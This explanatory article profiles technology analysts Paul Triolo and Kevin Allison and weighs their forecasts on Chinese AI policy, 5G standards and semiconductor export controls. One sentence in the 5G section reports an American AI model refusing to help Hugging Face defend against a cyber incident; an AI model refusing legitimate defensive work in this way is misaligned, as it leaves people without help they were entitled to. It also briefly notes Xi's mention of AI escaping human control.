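# Paul Triolo and Kevin Allison's analysis of China and technology at Eurasia Group and after

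## Who are Paul Triolo and Kevin Allison, and what was their job at Eurasia Group?

Paul Triolo and Kevin Allison are technology policy analysts who worked together at Eurasia Group, a New York consultancy that advises investors and companies on politics. Triolo headed its geotechnology practice, which the firm set up in 2016 to study how politics and technology affect each other, and Allison was his deputy. They wrote publicly there about China's plans for artificial intelligence, 5G mobile networks, semiconductors and the regulation of large technology companies. In January 2022 both men moved to Albright Stonebridge Group, an advisory firm founded by former US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright. Triolo is now a partner there, and Allison has started his own firm.

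What Triolo and Allison told paying clients is private, so outsiders can compare only their public reports, columns and interviews with later events.

### What a political-risk consultancy sells

Ian Bremmer founded Eurasia Group in 1998. According to the firm's *Who We Are*, he wanted to bring political science to investors and company executives, who often have to commit money before they know what a government will do. In *Manufacturing Risk*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, Gomart and Pont (2025) give examples of what executives ask, such as whether leaving the Russian market is really necessary or what might lead China to act against Taiwan.

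Eurasia Group's clients mostly buy access to its analysts. *Political risk advisory* lists meetings, phone calls, custom briefings and workshops, along with daily research. *Management consulting* describes the firm's longer projects. Its consultants write scenarios for a company's strategic plan, or advise on foreign acquisitions, where the buyer needs to know how the government treats foreign owners and whether profits can leave the country. They also help companies choose indicators that show whether a risk is growing or fading. *Figuring out how politics affects your business is what we do* lists clients ranging from hedge funds and institutional investors to family businesses and very large multinationals.

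A pension fund that owns shares in a European maker of mobile-network equipment, for example, might want to know whether governments will shut Chinese suppliers out of 5G networks, and how much business the European firm would gain if they did. The analyst has to judge how determined Washington is, how far its allies will follow and how Beijing might respond, because no formula gives the answer. Gomart and Pont use the economist Frank Knight's distinction between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot, and they put geopolitics closer to uncertainty. On that view, the client is paying for informed judgement, even when the product includes indexes and charts.

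Gomart and Pont say that firms in this market regularly publish general reports to promote their services. Eurasia Group's handling of its 5G report fits that description. When Eurasia Group (2018) announced the report, it put the full text online for anyone to download and offered interviews with the authors. A free report shows prospective clients what the analysts know and gets the analysts' names into the press. It doesn't explain what the forecast means for a particular client's suppliers or shareholdings, which is the part a client would pay for. The firm also has an outlet for the general public, GZERO Media, which it launched in 2017 and which publishes the newsletter *Signal*.

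Gomart and Pont's harsher criticism is that free geopolitical reports, taken together, share an assumption that globalisation will continue despite the turbulence, and that they serve less to predict ruptures than to build agreement about where to invest. Their detailed cases are the four big audit firms and strategy consultancies such as McKinsey. One of the audit firms, KPMG, has had a partnership with Eurasia Group since 2017. The criticism doesn't fit the geotechnology practice well, because by 2018 its analysts were publicly warning that the world's technology industry might split into a US-led and a China-led system.

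### The geotechnology practice

Eurasia Group said in 2018 that the practice helped clients with everything from the political risks of new technologies, such as 5G and AI, to regulation around the world. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, says Triolo also covered cybersecurity, internet governance, automation, green technology, financial technology and blockchain. His clients at Eurasia Group were often financial institutions. The Cairo Review mentions pension funds, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds).

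Triolo ran the team and spoke for it. Allison was a director in the practice. PharmaBoardroom's *Kevin Allison* says he worked closely with Triolo on how rapid innovation changes relations among states, citizens and non-state groups, and what those changes mean for companies and investors. Sources differ on Allison's rank. Albright Stonebridge Group's *Welcoming Xiaoqing Boynton, Paul Triolo, and Kevin Allison* (2022), the press release announcing their move, calls him deputy head of the practice. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, calls him its former co-head, and CogX Festival's *Kevin Allison*, a speaker biography, calls him a co-founder. The press release was written when he changed jobs, so "deputy head" is the safest title for his last years there. He may well have helped to found the team too.

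Eurasia Group still runs the practice, now with different staff. According to the firm, Xiaomeng Lu, a director who earlier led the China practice at the consultancy Access Partnership, oversees its research agenda. She was commenting on technology companies in the press as recently as November 2026. Heather West, who held policy posts at Google, Meta and Mozilla, advises clients on AI, cybersecurity and data rules, according to the firm. AI is now a larger part of the practice's remit. Eurasia Group's *Geotechnology* lists AI's energy demand and its effect on jobs alongside the older subject of competition between the United States and China.

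### Two careers

Triolo earned a degree in electrical engineering at Pennsylvania State University and started work at a Silicon Valley firm that tested semiconductors. Table.Media's *Paul Triolo* (2022) traces his interest in China to a *New York Times* story about the country's rise that he read in 1987. He was then working in the chip industry and as a Russian-language translator, and had just begun to study international relations, in which he holds a master's degree from the Catholic University. He later spent more than 25 years in the US government, where he analysed China's rise as a technology power and advised senior policymakers. His employers since then describe his government posts as senior but don't name the agency. He went from government to Eurasia Group.

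Allison came from journalism. He studied biochemistry at the University of Missouri, spent 2000–01 in Austria as a Fulbright scholar and earned a master's degree in public policy at Harvard. He started at the *Financial Times* in London and later covered Silicon Valley for the paper from New York and San Francisco. After working in share sales at the bank UBS, he became a columnist at Reuters, and in 2015 he held a journalism fellowship at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. GZERO Media's *Kevin Allison* lists him as both a senior editor of *Signal* and a director in Eurasia Group's geotechnology practice, working from Washington. *Kevin Allison* from SEMI, a chip industry trade association, places him in Berlin. Much of his public writing was therefore journalism for a general audience, on subjects he also advised clients about.

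Albright Stonebridge Group announced both appointments on 31 January 2022. Triolo became senior vice president for China and technology policy lead. Allison became vice president for Europe and Eurasia and for technology policy. James O'Brien, who led the firm's European practice, said it hired Allison partly because Europe was setting the global pace in regulating technology. The firm then belonged to Dentons Global Advisors and is now part of DGA Group.

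Triolo had risen to partner by October 2025, when ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, last updated his biography. DGA Group's *Paul Triolo* still gave that title in August 2026, along with the post of technology policy lead. He has held several think-tank posts alongside his consulting:

- He advises the Paulson Institute, where he began work on Chinese AI and semiconductors while still at Eurasia Group. DGA Group lists the role as current, though The Cairo Review puts it in the past.
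- He joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies as a non-resident senior associate, an appointment that CSIS's *Paul Triolo* marked with an interview about his career. The Cairo Review treats this post as over.
- He is an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis.

Allison's job changes after 2022 are harder to date. By July 2024 he had founded Minerva Technology Policy Advisors, a consultancy on AI and other new technologies, and had gone from vice president to senior adviser at Albright Stonebridge. Lawfare's *Kevin Allison* lists both posts. The consultancy is now called Minerva Technology Futures, and Allison is its president. He is also a senior fellow in CEPA's technology policy programme. It is unclear whether he still advises Albright Stonebridge. DGA Group's *Kevin Allison* listed him as a senior adviser in August 2026,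 but CEPA writes that he "previously advised" there, which may refer only to his earlier job as vice president.

### Export controls and technical standards

Triolo and Allison wrote repeatedly about two kinds of rule, one of which is export controls. These are government rules that require a licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad, or forbid the sale. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export controls for advanced chips. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, issued in November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because US officials see a higher risk there that the chips will be passed on to a forbidden buyer. The exporter doesn't need this licence if the customer is a US company or has a US parent, provided the exporter meets certain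 reporting requirements.

A second part of the rule limits chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The bureau makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users. Whether a sale is legal can therefore depend on the chip, the country, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with the chip. The department can also restrict a single organisation by adding it to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology.

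A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together. A phone from one company can connect to a mast from another because both companies built to the same 5G standard. Engineers from competing companies negotiate these specifications, and a company gains if the group adopts its design, because the others then have to build to it. Governments care about standards for that reason, and also because American and Chinese equipment might not connect under rival standards, a danger the practice raised in its 5G report.

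### Clients and arguments

Both men advise companies that stand to gain or lose money from these rules. According to DGA Group, Allison's job at Albright Stonebridge is to help companies and investors understand how politics and regulation affect 5G, AI, semiconductors, supply chains and cross-border data flows. According to the Cairo Review, Triolo works with leading companies on AI and semiconductor policy and manages the firm's relationships with several large and medium-sized AI clients, some of which develop the technology themselves. He helps companies prepare to deal with regulators in the United States, the European Union and China.

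A chip designer with customers in China loses sales when Washington tightens its controls. If an adviser to such a company argues that the controls will fail, the conclusion suits the client. Readers then have good reason to look closely at the evidence and to read analysts who have no such clients, but the client's interest doesn't show that the argument is wrong or that the client influenced it. The biographies describe kinds of clients without naming companies, so an outsider cannot match Triolo's or Allison's positions to companies that paid for advice.

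The clients also want different things. A maker of network equipment may welcome rules that keep out its Chinese competitors, while a company that sells components to those competitors will want the rules relaxed. A hedge fund that trades on a forecast needs it to be accurate, whichever way the policy goes. Investors made up much of Triolo's clientele at Eurasia Group, but since 2022 his work has included helping companies engage with regulators, so the possible influence of clients' interests is probably a greater concern in his writing from that period. Eurasia Group's multinational clients had stakes in policy too. The firm says it is committed to analysis "free of political bias and the influence of private interests", but outside readers cannot check whether it meets that commitment.

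Readers can compare what Triolo argued before and after he changed employers. A view he already held in 2018 cannot have come from clients he acquired in 2022. His client work also gives him knowledge that most commentators lack. So do the unofficial "Track 2" dialogues with China on semiconductors, export controls and AI, in which he has taken part, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Paul Triolo*.

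Publications differ in how much they tell readers about these interests. The Wire China, a business magazine, says on its author page, *Paul Triolo*, that his firm advises semiconductor companies, social media companies and firms in the AI supply chain. American Affairs, a policy journal that has published his long essays on Chinese chips and US export controls, gives only his Asia Society title on its author page, also called *Paul Triolo*.

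## How did Triolo read China's plans for AI and its role in technical standards?

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP) on 20 July 2017. Its main goal was to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Triolo helped translate the plan into English for Creemers, Webster and colleagues' *Full Translation* (2017). On 1 August the four translators published an analysis of the plan through DigiChina, then a project of the think tank New America.

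### Ministries and companies

Triolo and Graham Webster, then at Yale Law School, wrote one part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), an analysis by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues. They argued that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which they thought was losing influence, had driven China's AI plan partly to stay relevant. The plan tied AI to almost every other state science programme and put a new AI office inside the ministry.

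But Triolo and Webster doubted that officials would lead the actual work. Private companies were gathering the data and could pay more for talent. They wrote that China would be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, "though it may not be a government plan that makes the difference".

That judgement has held up well. In late 2017 the science ministry named four companies to an AI "National Team": Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the voice-recognition company iFlytek. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) collects four signed accounts of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, by Alvin Wang Graylin, Triolo and colleagues. In his account, Triolo lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax as the developers of the leading Chinese models. Only Alibaba was on the national team, and the other four companies didn't exist when the AIDP came out. The state has since moved closer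 to some of them. Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, writes in his account that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned.

The 2017 brief's argument about language looks weaker. Triolo and Webster thought language would limit the significance of a Chinese lead, because a company with excellent Chinese-language software couldn't necessarily sell it in other languages. Today's large language models work in many languages, and Graylin reports that Chinese labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

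They also suggested that AI might increase the technology industry's influence in Chinese politics. Three years later Beijing stopped the share sale of Alibaba's finance affiliate, Ant Group, and began a long campaign to discipline the industry. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe Chinese AI policy since 2017 as alternating between control and growth, depending on how Beijing views China's technology and economy.

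### Two papers, twelve weeks apart

On 6 December 2017 Eurasia Group published a white paper by Triolo and Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who runs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. They argued that a "US-China AI duopoly" had "already arrived", as Quartz reported, and that the size of a country's datasets was "the most important source of competitive advantage in AI".

China had 800 million internet users, and the paper forecast that Chinese consumers would spend about $8 trillion through mobile payments in 2017, some 50 times the American figure. They also ordered ten times as many meals by phone as Americans. According to Axios' *New paper* (2017), they used shared bicycles 300 times as much, and the paper called China's data advantage "insurmountable by other countries". With the AI of that period, a company training software to spot fraudulent payments, for example,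 needed records of past payments, and a Chinese company had far more of them.

In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) called reports that China had overtaken the United States "unfounded". Jimmy Goodrich was then vice president for global policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chipmakers. He and Triolo found that China had fewer than a dozen universities with advanced AI programmes and too few people qualified to teach in them, while the United States had many dozens of such universities.

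The gap in chips was wider. China had no serious competitor in graphics processors, which companies use to train AI models. The only Chinese maker with money from the national chip fund was working on technology about ten years old, for the military. The world's ten biggest spenders on chip research and development spent $35.9 billion in 2017, and none of them was Chinese. Beijing was putting more than $40 billion into memory chips and contract manufacturing, both relatively mature technologies, but had made no similar effort on processors for AI.

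The essay is also the fullest account Triolo gave of how the Chinese government divided up the work:

| Body | Its part in carrying out the AIDP |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Led the office that coordinated the plan with 15 other agencies; controlled most central research funding |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Planned investment, gave grants to AI companies and had a say over foreign investment |
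| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Ran industrial policy and wrote a three-year AI action plan for 2018–2020 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Handled law, regulation and standards, particularly on data |
| Ministry of Public Security | Used facial recognition in policing |
| People's Liberation Army | Sought to adopt private companies' advances; three of its organisations sat in the coordinating office |

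Triolo and Goodrich warned that the science ministry led only in name, and that the development commission was at least as influential because it could hand out money quickly. Their warning fits what happened around the July 2026 conference in Shanghai when, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, the development commission published a plan for international AI cooperation and the cyberspace administration published an initiative on governing AI agents.

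The two papers conflict less than their headlines suggest. Lee and Triolo wrote mainly about applications, where companies had plenty of customers and data, and they conceded that China lagged in engineering talent and in the hardware for robots and self-driving cars. Triolo and Goodrich wrote about research and chips. They agreed that China's internet companies were strong, and they thanked Lee for comments on their draft.

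Triolo's work with Lee and his work with Goodrich conflict on two points. One is what matters most for leadership in AI. Triolo and Goodrich wrote that leadership also required being at the front of research on algorithms, where China trailed. They called the foreign lead in established AI chips "insurmountable", the word Lee and Triolo had used for China's data.

The other question is whether government plans work. Lee and Triolo took the AIDP seriously because earlier orders from the top had succeeded. Beijing announced in 2010 that it would lead the world in high-speed rail, and by 2017 China had 60% of the market. Triolo and Goodrich asked whether the AIDP would peter out, as the "big data" and "internet of things" plans seemed to have done. Rail is the weaker comparison, because a state can order track and trains but not research results.

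Each paper's emphasis suited its co-author's business, so the points shared by all three pieces, including the August brief, are the safest guide to Triolo's own view. All three describe Chinese companies as strong in applications and China as behind in AI hardware.

The later essay's view of what matters most has held up better. Large language models learn mostly from text, much of it public, so records of Chinese payments and meal orders helped China little in building them. Chips became the main constraint. Graylin reports that Chinese practitioners put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia-class hardware outside China. The argument about data still holds in narrower fields. One health company told Graylin that it had free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a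 year, and he knows of nothing similar in the United States or the European Union.

The word "duopoly" was premature in 2017, given what Triolo wrote about chips and research twelve weeks later. In late 2026 it is a fair description, with the United States ahead. By Moonshot's own tests, its Kimi K3 model, released in July, came close to the leading American models on a number of coding and agent tasks but didn't beat them across the board. Kaiser Kuo, host of Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), counted it as the fourth arguably frontier-class Chinese release in a month. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) goes further on China's long-run strength and argues that the United States can't match China's scale without allies. Lee and Triolo also expected Baidu to keep trailing Google in AI, and it has.

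### Standards for AI

The AIDP uses the Chinese word for "standards" 24 times, almost as often as the word for "policy". *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, which Triolo wrote for DigiChina in June 2018 with Jeffrey Ding and Samm Sacks, both specialists in Chinese technology policy, examines why. It discusses a white paper on AI standards that a Chinese government institute had published that January, and an April meeting in Beijing of a new committee, SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had set up SC 42 in October 2017 to write international standards for AI.

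Triolo and his co-authors found that China had several motives for working on AI standards. Common formats would let companies pool data and connect their systems. Companies whose patents became part of a standard would collect royalties from everyone who used it. Tests for products such as service robots might prevent accidents and keep the public's trust. Beijing also wanted what officials call a "right to speak", because it felt that others had written the rules of the internet without it.

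Inside China, many standards work more like regulation. They fill in the details of a law, and auditors can check companies against them even where they aren't formally binding. Ding, Sacks and Triolo worried that if China brought that approach to international work on bias, transparency and ethics, government-run technical bodies might gain influence at the expense of the independent civic groups that take part in the debate in North America and Europe.

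Two facts limit that danger. ISO and IEC give each participating country's standards body one vote, so China can host meetings and supply drafts but can't pass a standard alone. Companies also took part in the Chinese effort alongside the government. Of the 30 organisations that Triolo and Goodrich list as the white paper's authors, they class 18 as private Chinese companies. Three more are foreign: IBM, Intel and the Japanese electronics maker Matsushita.

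### The 5G paper

Triolo and Allison returned to standards in November 2018, in Eurasia Group's white paper on the geopolitics of 5G. The specifications for mobile networks are written by 3GPP, an industry body that brings together standards organisations from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Its working groups negotiate over companies' written proposals until they reach consensus, and 3GPP then freezes the result as a numbered release. By late 2024 companies had made more than 80,000 technical contributions on 5G, with Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia submitting the most, according to LexisNexis' *2026 Global 5G Patent Ranking* (2026).

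Some American critics feared that Chinese influence in 3GPP would make 5G itself unsafe. Triolo and Allison called this worry "a red herring". Anyone can read a standard, and the risk lies with the supplier that builds equipment to it. A network operator that buys from Huawei has to trust Huawei's equipment and software updates, while one that buys from Ericsson doesn't, even though both suppliers follow the same specification.

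The distinction is sound, although engineers can still overlook a mistake or weakness in a public standard. A deliberate flaw would have to get past competitors who have good reason to expose it. But the argument doesn't apply to the AI standards that worried Triolo and his co-authors in June. A standard on bias or transparency defines acceptable behaviour, so people disagree about the content of the standard itself.

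The paper made several forecasts, and most of them can now be checked.

**First-mover gains.** Eurasia Group expected China to gain "some first-mover advantage" from building standalone 5G, which has its own core network instead of relying on the 4G one, at commercial scale. China built faster and on a larger scale than anyone else, but T-Mobile switched on a nationwide standalone network in the United States in August 2020, a few months before the Chinese carriers did. China's gains beyond equipment sales are harder to show, since most of what people do on 5G phones also works on 4G.

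The paper said Britain and Canada might act against Chinese suppliers, and both did. The UK first allowed Huawei a limited role in January 2020. It reversed that decision in July, after new US restrictions on Huawei's chip supply, and told operators to remove the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Canada announced its ban on Huawei and ZTE, China's other large network supplier, in May 2022. The British reversal fits the recipe argument, because officials were worried about Huawei's products and the chips inside them, not the 5G standard.

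China Telecom and China Unicom agreed in September 2019 to build and share a 5G network together, but they did not merge.

The practice warned of a split into US-led and China-led systems, and that split has gone a long way in network equipment. The 5G standard hasn't split, though, and Huawei still works on it alongside its European competitors. AI has also split only partly. Kristy Loke, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues' collection, notes that the AI platform Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to defend itself in a cyber incident after an American model refused to help.

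The forecast for standard essential patents was that China's share would rise from about 10% to about 40%. Nobody can avoid using these patents when building to a given standard. LexisNexis found that by October 2024 companies headquartered in China held over 40% of the patent families (groups of patents on one invention) declared for 5G, while American, Korean and European companies held 15–20% each. LexisNexis (2026) later counted 14 Chinese companies among the 50 largest owners, with Huawei in the leading group.

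Patents declared essential to a standard aren't always essential, so that may be weaker confirmation than it looks. Companies decide for themselves which patents to declare, and some declare far more than others. If one company declares 1,000 patent families of which 10% are essential, and another declares 500 of which 30% are, the second has 150 essential families to the first one's 100, despite declaring half as many.

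*5G patent leadership by country*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, adjusts 2020 data in this way, using evidence on individual companies from the High Court of England and Wales. It finds that EU companies held the largest combined share, though China's position may have improved since then. Triolo and Allison were right about declarations, but their forecast about essential patents remains unproven.

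### Are Chinese standards a strategic threat?

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China wanted a leading role in setting global standards for AI, DW reported. China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) there, with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) describes the launch as a sign that Beijing is increasingly comfortable promoting non-Western ideas of governance, especially to developing countries.

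Graylin sets out the sceptics' argument that China could use WAICO to set standards and make members dependent on Chinese technology before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China similarly calls WAICO a way to push developing countries towards Chinese AI. She adds that China hasn't had much success with such organisations before, and that she won't believe this one is gaining ground until more countries join.

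In 2018, Triolo took China's political motives seriously in his piece with Ding and Sacks, but in his piece with Allison he rejected the specific fear that Chinese participation makes a network standard unsafe. Neither piece gives reason to see a large patent share as a weapon. Companies that declare essential 5G patents generally promise to license them on fair terms, so Huawei can charge foreign manufacturers but can't simply cut them off.

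The recipe argument does not cover patent royalties. LexisNexis notes that Chinese courts have become particularly active in setting worldwide royalty rates for standard-essential patents. That gives a Chinese state institution some influence over what foreign companies pay, regardless of who builds the equipment. This is more a commercial problem than a security one, but readers who treat a patent forecast only as a measure of technical success would miss it.

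### Chinese AI governance since 2025

Triolo was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, where Premier Li Qiang first proposed WAICO and the government released an action plan on global AI governance, according to Geopolitechs (2025). He discussed the conference from there with Kuo on Sinica Podcast (2025). The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, had emerged at the Paris AI summit that February. Triolo called its appearance an important milestone that year.

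Carnegie Endowment (2025) was more cautious about the association, judging that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions and that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was economic growth.

After the 2026 conference, Triolo wrote that Beijing was building a network of institutions to work on AI safety, and that foreign observers may have been asking the wrong question when they spent two years looking for China's AI safety institute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains advanced models and has built OpenCompass, a large system for testing them. Tsinghua University works on international evaluation standards, and a Beijing institute under the researcher Zeng Yi studies catastrophic risks. Triolo described this as a growing division of labour and called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking".

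Other specialists agree that something changed, but are less sure how much. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, says in DigiChina's forum that Xi's speech contained his first known reference to AI systems escaping human control. She doesn't think it shows that Chinese leaders share the worries of Western safety researchers. Xiaomeng Lu, who now leads research at Triolo's old practice, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and leaves open whether action will follow.

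Graylin, who attended the same conference, came away with a different impression. Chinese labs told him that they treat safety mostly as complying with rules, and regulators still care mainly about politically sensitive content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the two sides can easily misunderstand each other.

Both accounts can be right, because Triolo was looking mainly at research institutions and Graylin at companies and regulators. But Triolo's claim that China has "largely settled" whether it needs dedicated safety institutions rests heavily on what people said at an event the Chinese government uses to present itself to the world. He also concedes a serious weakness: there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a competitor's model before release, or that its findings affect what regulators approve. In 2018 he and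 Goodrich had warned that alliances like the development commission's AI industry alliance, another network of ministries, institutes and companies, had a mixed record.

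## What did they forecast about China's chips, and was Triolo right to doubt US export controls?

Triolo and Allison's September 2020 paper for Eurasia Group, *The Geopolitics of Semiconductors*, examined how Washington was using China's dependence on foreign chip factories against Huawei. Most of its forecasts have held up, though Chinese engineers made more progress with old machines than it predicted. Triolo later became a persistent critic of US export controls. He was right that they would push Chinese companies to replace American technology, but the evidence is weaker for his suggestion that the United States has gained little from them.

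### The argument of the 2020 report

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean denser chips. Each new node needs a more expensive factory and more research. By the report's count, 94 manufacturers could work at the old 180 nm node at the end of 2019, 11 at 16/14 nm and five at 10/7 nm. Only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States were still trying to reach 5 nm. GlobalFoundries, another large manufacturer, gave up on 7 nm in 2018, mainly because of the cost of the tools.

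China's best manufacturer, SMIC, was three to five years behind those three, although national and local funds had earmarked more than $200 billion for the industry. One obstacle was access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon, and a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They produce it by firing lasers at tiny beads of tin in a vacuum, which turns the tin into a glowing plasma. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines commercially. They cost more than $140 million each, and Washington was pressing the Dutch government to keep them from SMIC.

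Chinese companies could still order advanced chips from Taiwan. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, accounted for 14% of TSMC's revenue in early 2020. On 15 May the US Commerce Department blocked such orders by amending the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Because TSMC's factory used American tools, TSMC now needed a US licence to deliver chips designed by HiSilicon, even if they never passed through the United States, and the department's policy was to refuse.

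TSMC stopped taking HiSilicon's orders that month. Triolo and Allison thought the rule was arguably a bigger step than putting Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, because Huawei's suppliers had found many ways around the list.

They expected such measures to split the industry into a "blue" supply chain for the United States and a "red" one for China, with TSMC under pressure from both sides. They also thought Taiwan would become less secure without TSMC's business with Chinese companies, which gave Beijing a reason to keep the peace.

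### The forecasts and the record

According to the report, no Chinese company was likely to join the top tier of chip manufacturers within a decade. That forecast runs to 2030 and looks likely to hold. In early 2026 the leading manufacturers were at 3 and 2 nm. SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity that year and was running a pilot line at 5 nm, according to the newsletter AI Central (2026).

A second forecast was too pessimistic about SMIC. The report said that without EUV, the company "may have no viable path" below 7–10 nm in the foreseeable future. In July 2022 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, reported that SMIC had made a 7 nm chip with tools meant for 14 nm and above. Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher, then at Carnegie China, discussed the finding in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022). In August 2023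 Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7 nm chip from SMIC. CSIS points out that US controls were meant to stop both companies from getting past 10 nm.

SMIC did it by multi-patterning, or printing a single layer of the chip in several passes so that the older light can produce finer lines. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of ruining the chip. Triolo and Allison knew the method worked, because they noted in a footnote to the 2020 report that TSMC had first reached 7 nm this way, but they doubted that SMIC could use it to make chips in commercial quantities.

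Read strictly, their forecast was about nodes below 7 nm, and it has held up better there. In *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* (American Affairs, 2024), Triolo wrote that most industry observers put the limit of SMIC's DUV machines at 5 nm. The 2026 pilot line fits that estimate, but it doesn't show that SMIC can make 5 nm chips cheaply or in large numbers.

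The report named SMIC and the memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT as possible next targets for the Entity List. The Commerce Department added SMIC in December 2020 and YMTC two years later. In 2024 it planned to add CXMT but did not. Triolo thought this was probably because CXMT had taken steps to comply with US rules and was an important customer for Japanese toolmakers.

Triolo and Allison also expected the US to subsidize chip factories whoever won the 2020 election. The report discussed a package of up to $10 billion that Congress might pass within weeks. Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, with about $52 billion for the industry. The report was right about the policy, but its amount was much too low and its date too early.

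The report called military action against Taiwan over chips unlikely, and none has followed. It listed ways China might retaliate, including taking over TSMC's plants in China, stealing designs and recruiting engineers. It left out restricting mineral exports, which became Beijing's strongest means of retaliation. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which manufacturers need for products from cars to missiles.

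The supply chains have split only partly, as the report forecast, on the grounds that shortages of capital, skilled people and technology would limit the emergence of two wholly separate systems. For example, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Huawei was still drawing on stockpiled chips and supply from TSMC for its AI chips, and that its main bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

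### How good are Chinese AI chips?

The report's best technical forecast may be that Chinese companies would build systems from less advanced chips that were "good enough" for some uses. Huawei's Ascend 950PR now helps run DeepSeek's V4 model for users, a less demanding job than training it. AI Central says mass production of the chip began in April 2026, with a target of 750,000 by the end of the year. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed bulk orders, and Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

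These are large numbers of fairly weak chips. In mid-2026, David Feith wrote for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He added that the 950PR still lagged behind Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. If his ratio holds for the 950PR, Huawei's whole target for the year would match the power of roughly 94,000 to 150,000 of Nvidia's leading chips.

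Manufacturing is also wasteful. Triolo estimated in November 2024 that about 40% of the Ascend 910B chips SMIC made were usable, up from a reported 20% that summer. He warned that such figures were getting harder for outsiders to check, because China's chip industry association had told insiders in May 2024 not to share technical information with the media or outside consultants.

### Triolo's case against broad controls

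In October 2022 the Biden administration extended its export controls on China far beyond Huawei. It required licences for equipment that could make advanced memory chips or processors at 16/14 nm or better, and it restricted Americans from working at factories making these chips. Triolo set out his expectations for what would follow in *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (*American Affairs*, 2024).

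Triolo argued that before the controls, Chinese chip factories bought the best tools they could get, which were often American, so Chinese toolmakers struggled to find customers who would test their machines and help improve them. The controls forced American toolmakers to withdraw their staff from SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, and those factories suddenly needed local suppliers. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, forecast that its revenue would rise by 42–57% in 2023. Triolo concluded that the controls would eventually fail because chipmaking is applied science and "there is no single path" to a given level of performance.

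His early 2026 essay, *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, adds an argument about the cost to American companies. "Small yard, high fence" was the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies. Triolo argues that the controls expanded to cover whole supply chains, and that toolmakers lost sales in China that would have paid for research. He cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls impose "significant costs" on the American companies producing the technology. He also blames the controls for China's restrictions on rare earths.

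Triolo is most persuasive on memory. Memory chips don't need the most advanced lithography, so Chinese toolmakers can learn on them and then apply the lessons to processors. The controls also held back memory production before the AI boom created a shortage. Triolo wants Washington to lift the controls on memory. For processors, he proposes defining "advanced" as 3 or 2 nm and Nvidia's newest designs, and moving that limit as the industry progresses.

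Triolo held part of this view before he had his current clients. The 2020 report said that stricter controls would spur China to build its own production system, but also that further limits on chipmaking equipment would delay Chinese self-sufficiency. Both can be true, because controls make Chinese companies try harder while making the task more difficult. Triolo gives much more weight to the extra effort in his later essays.

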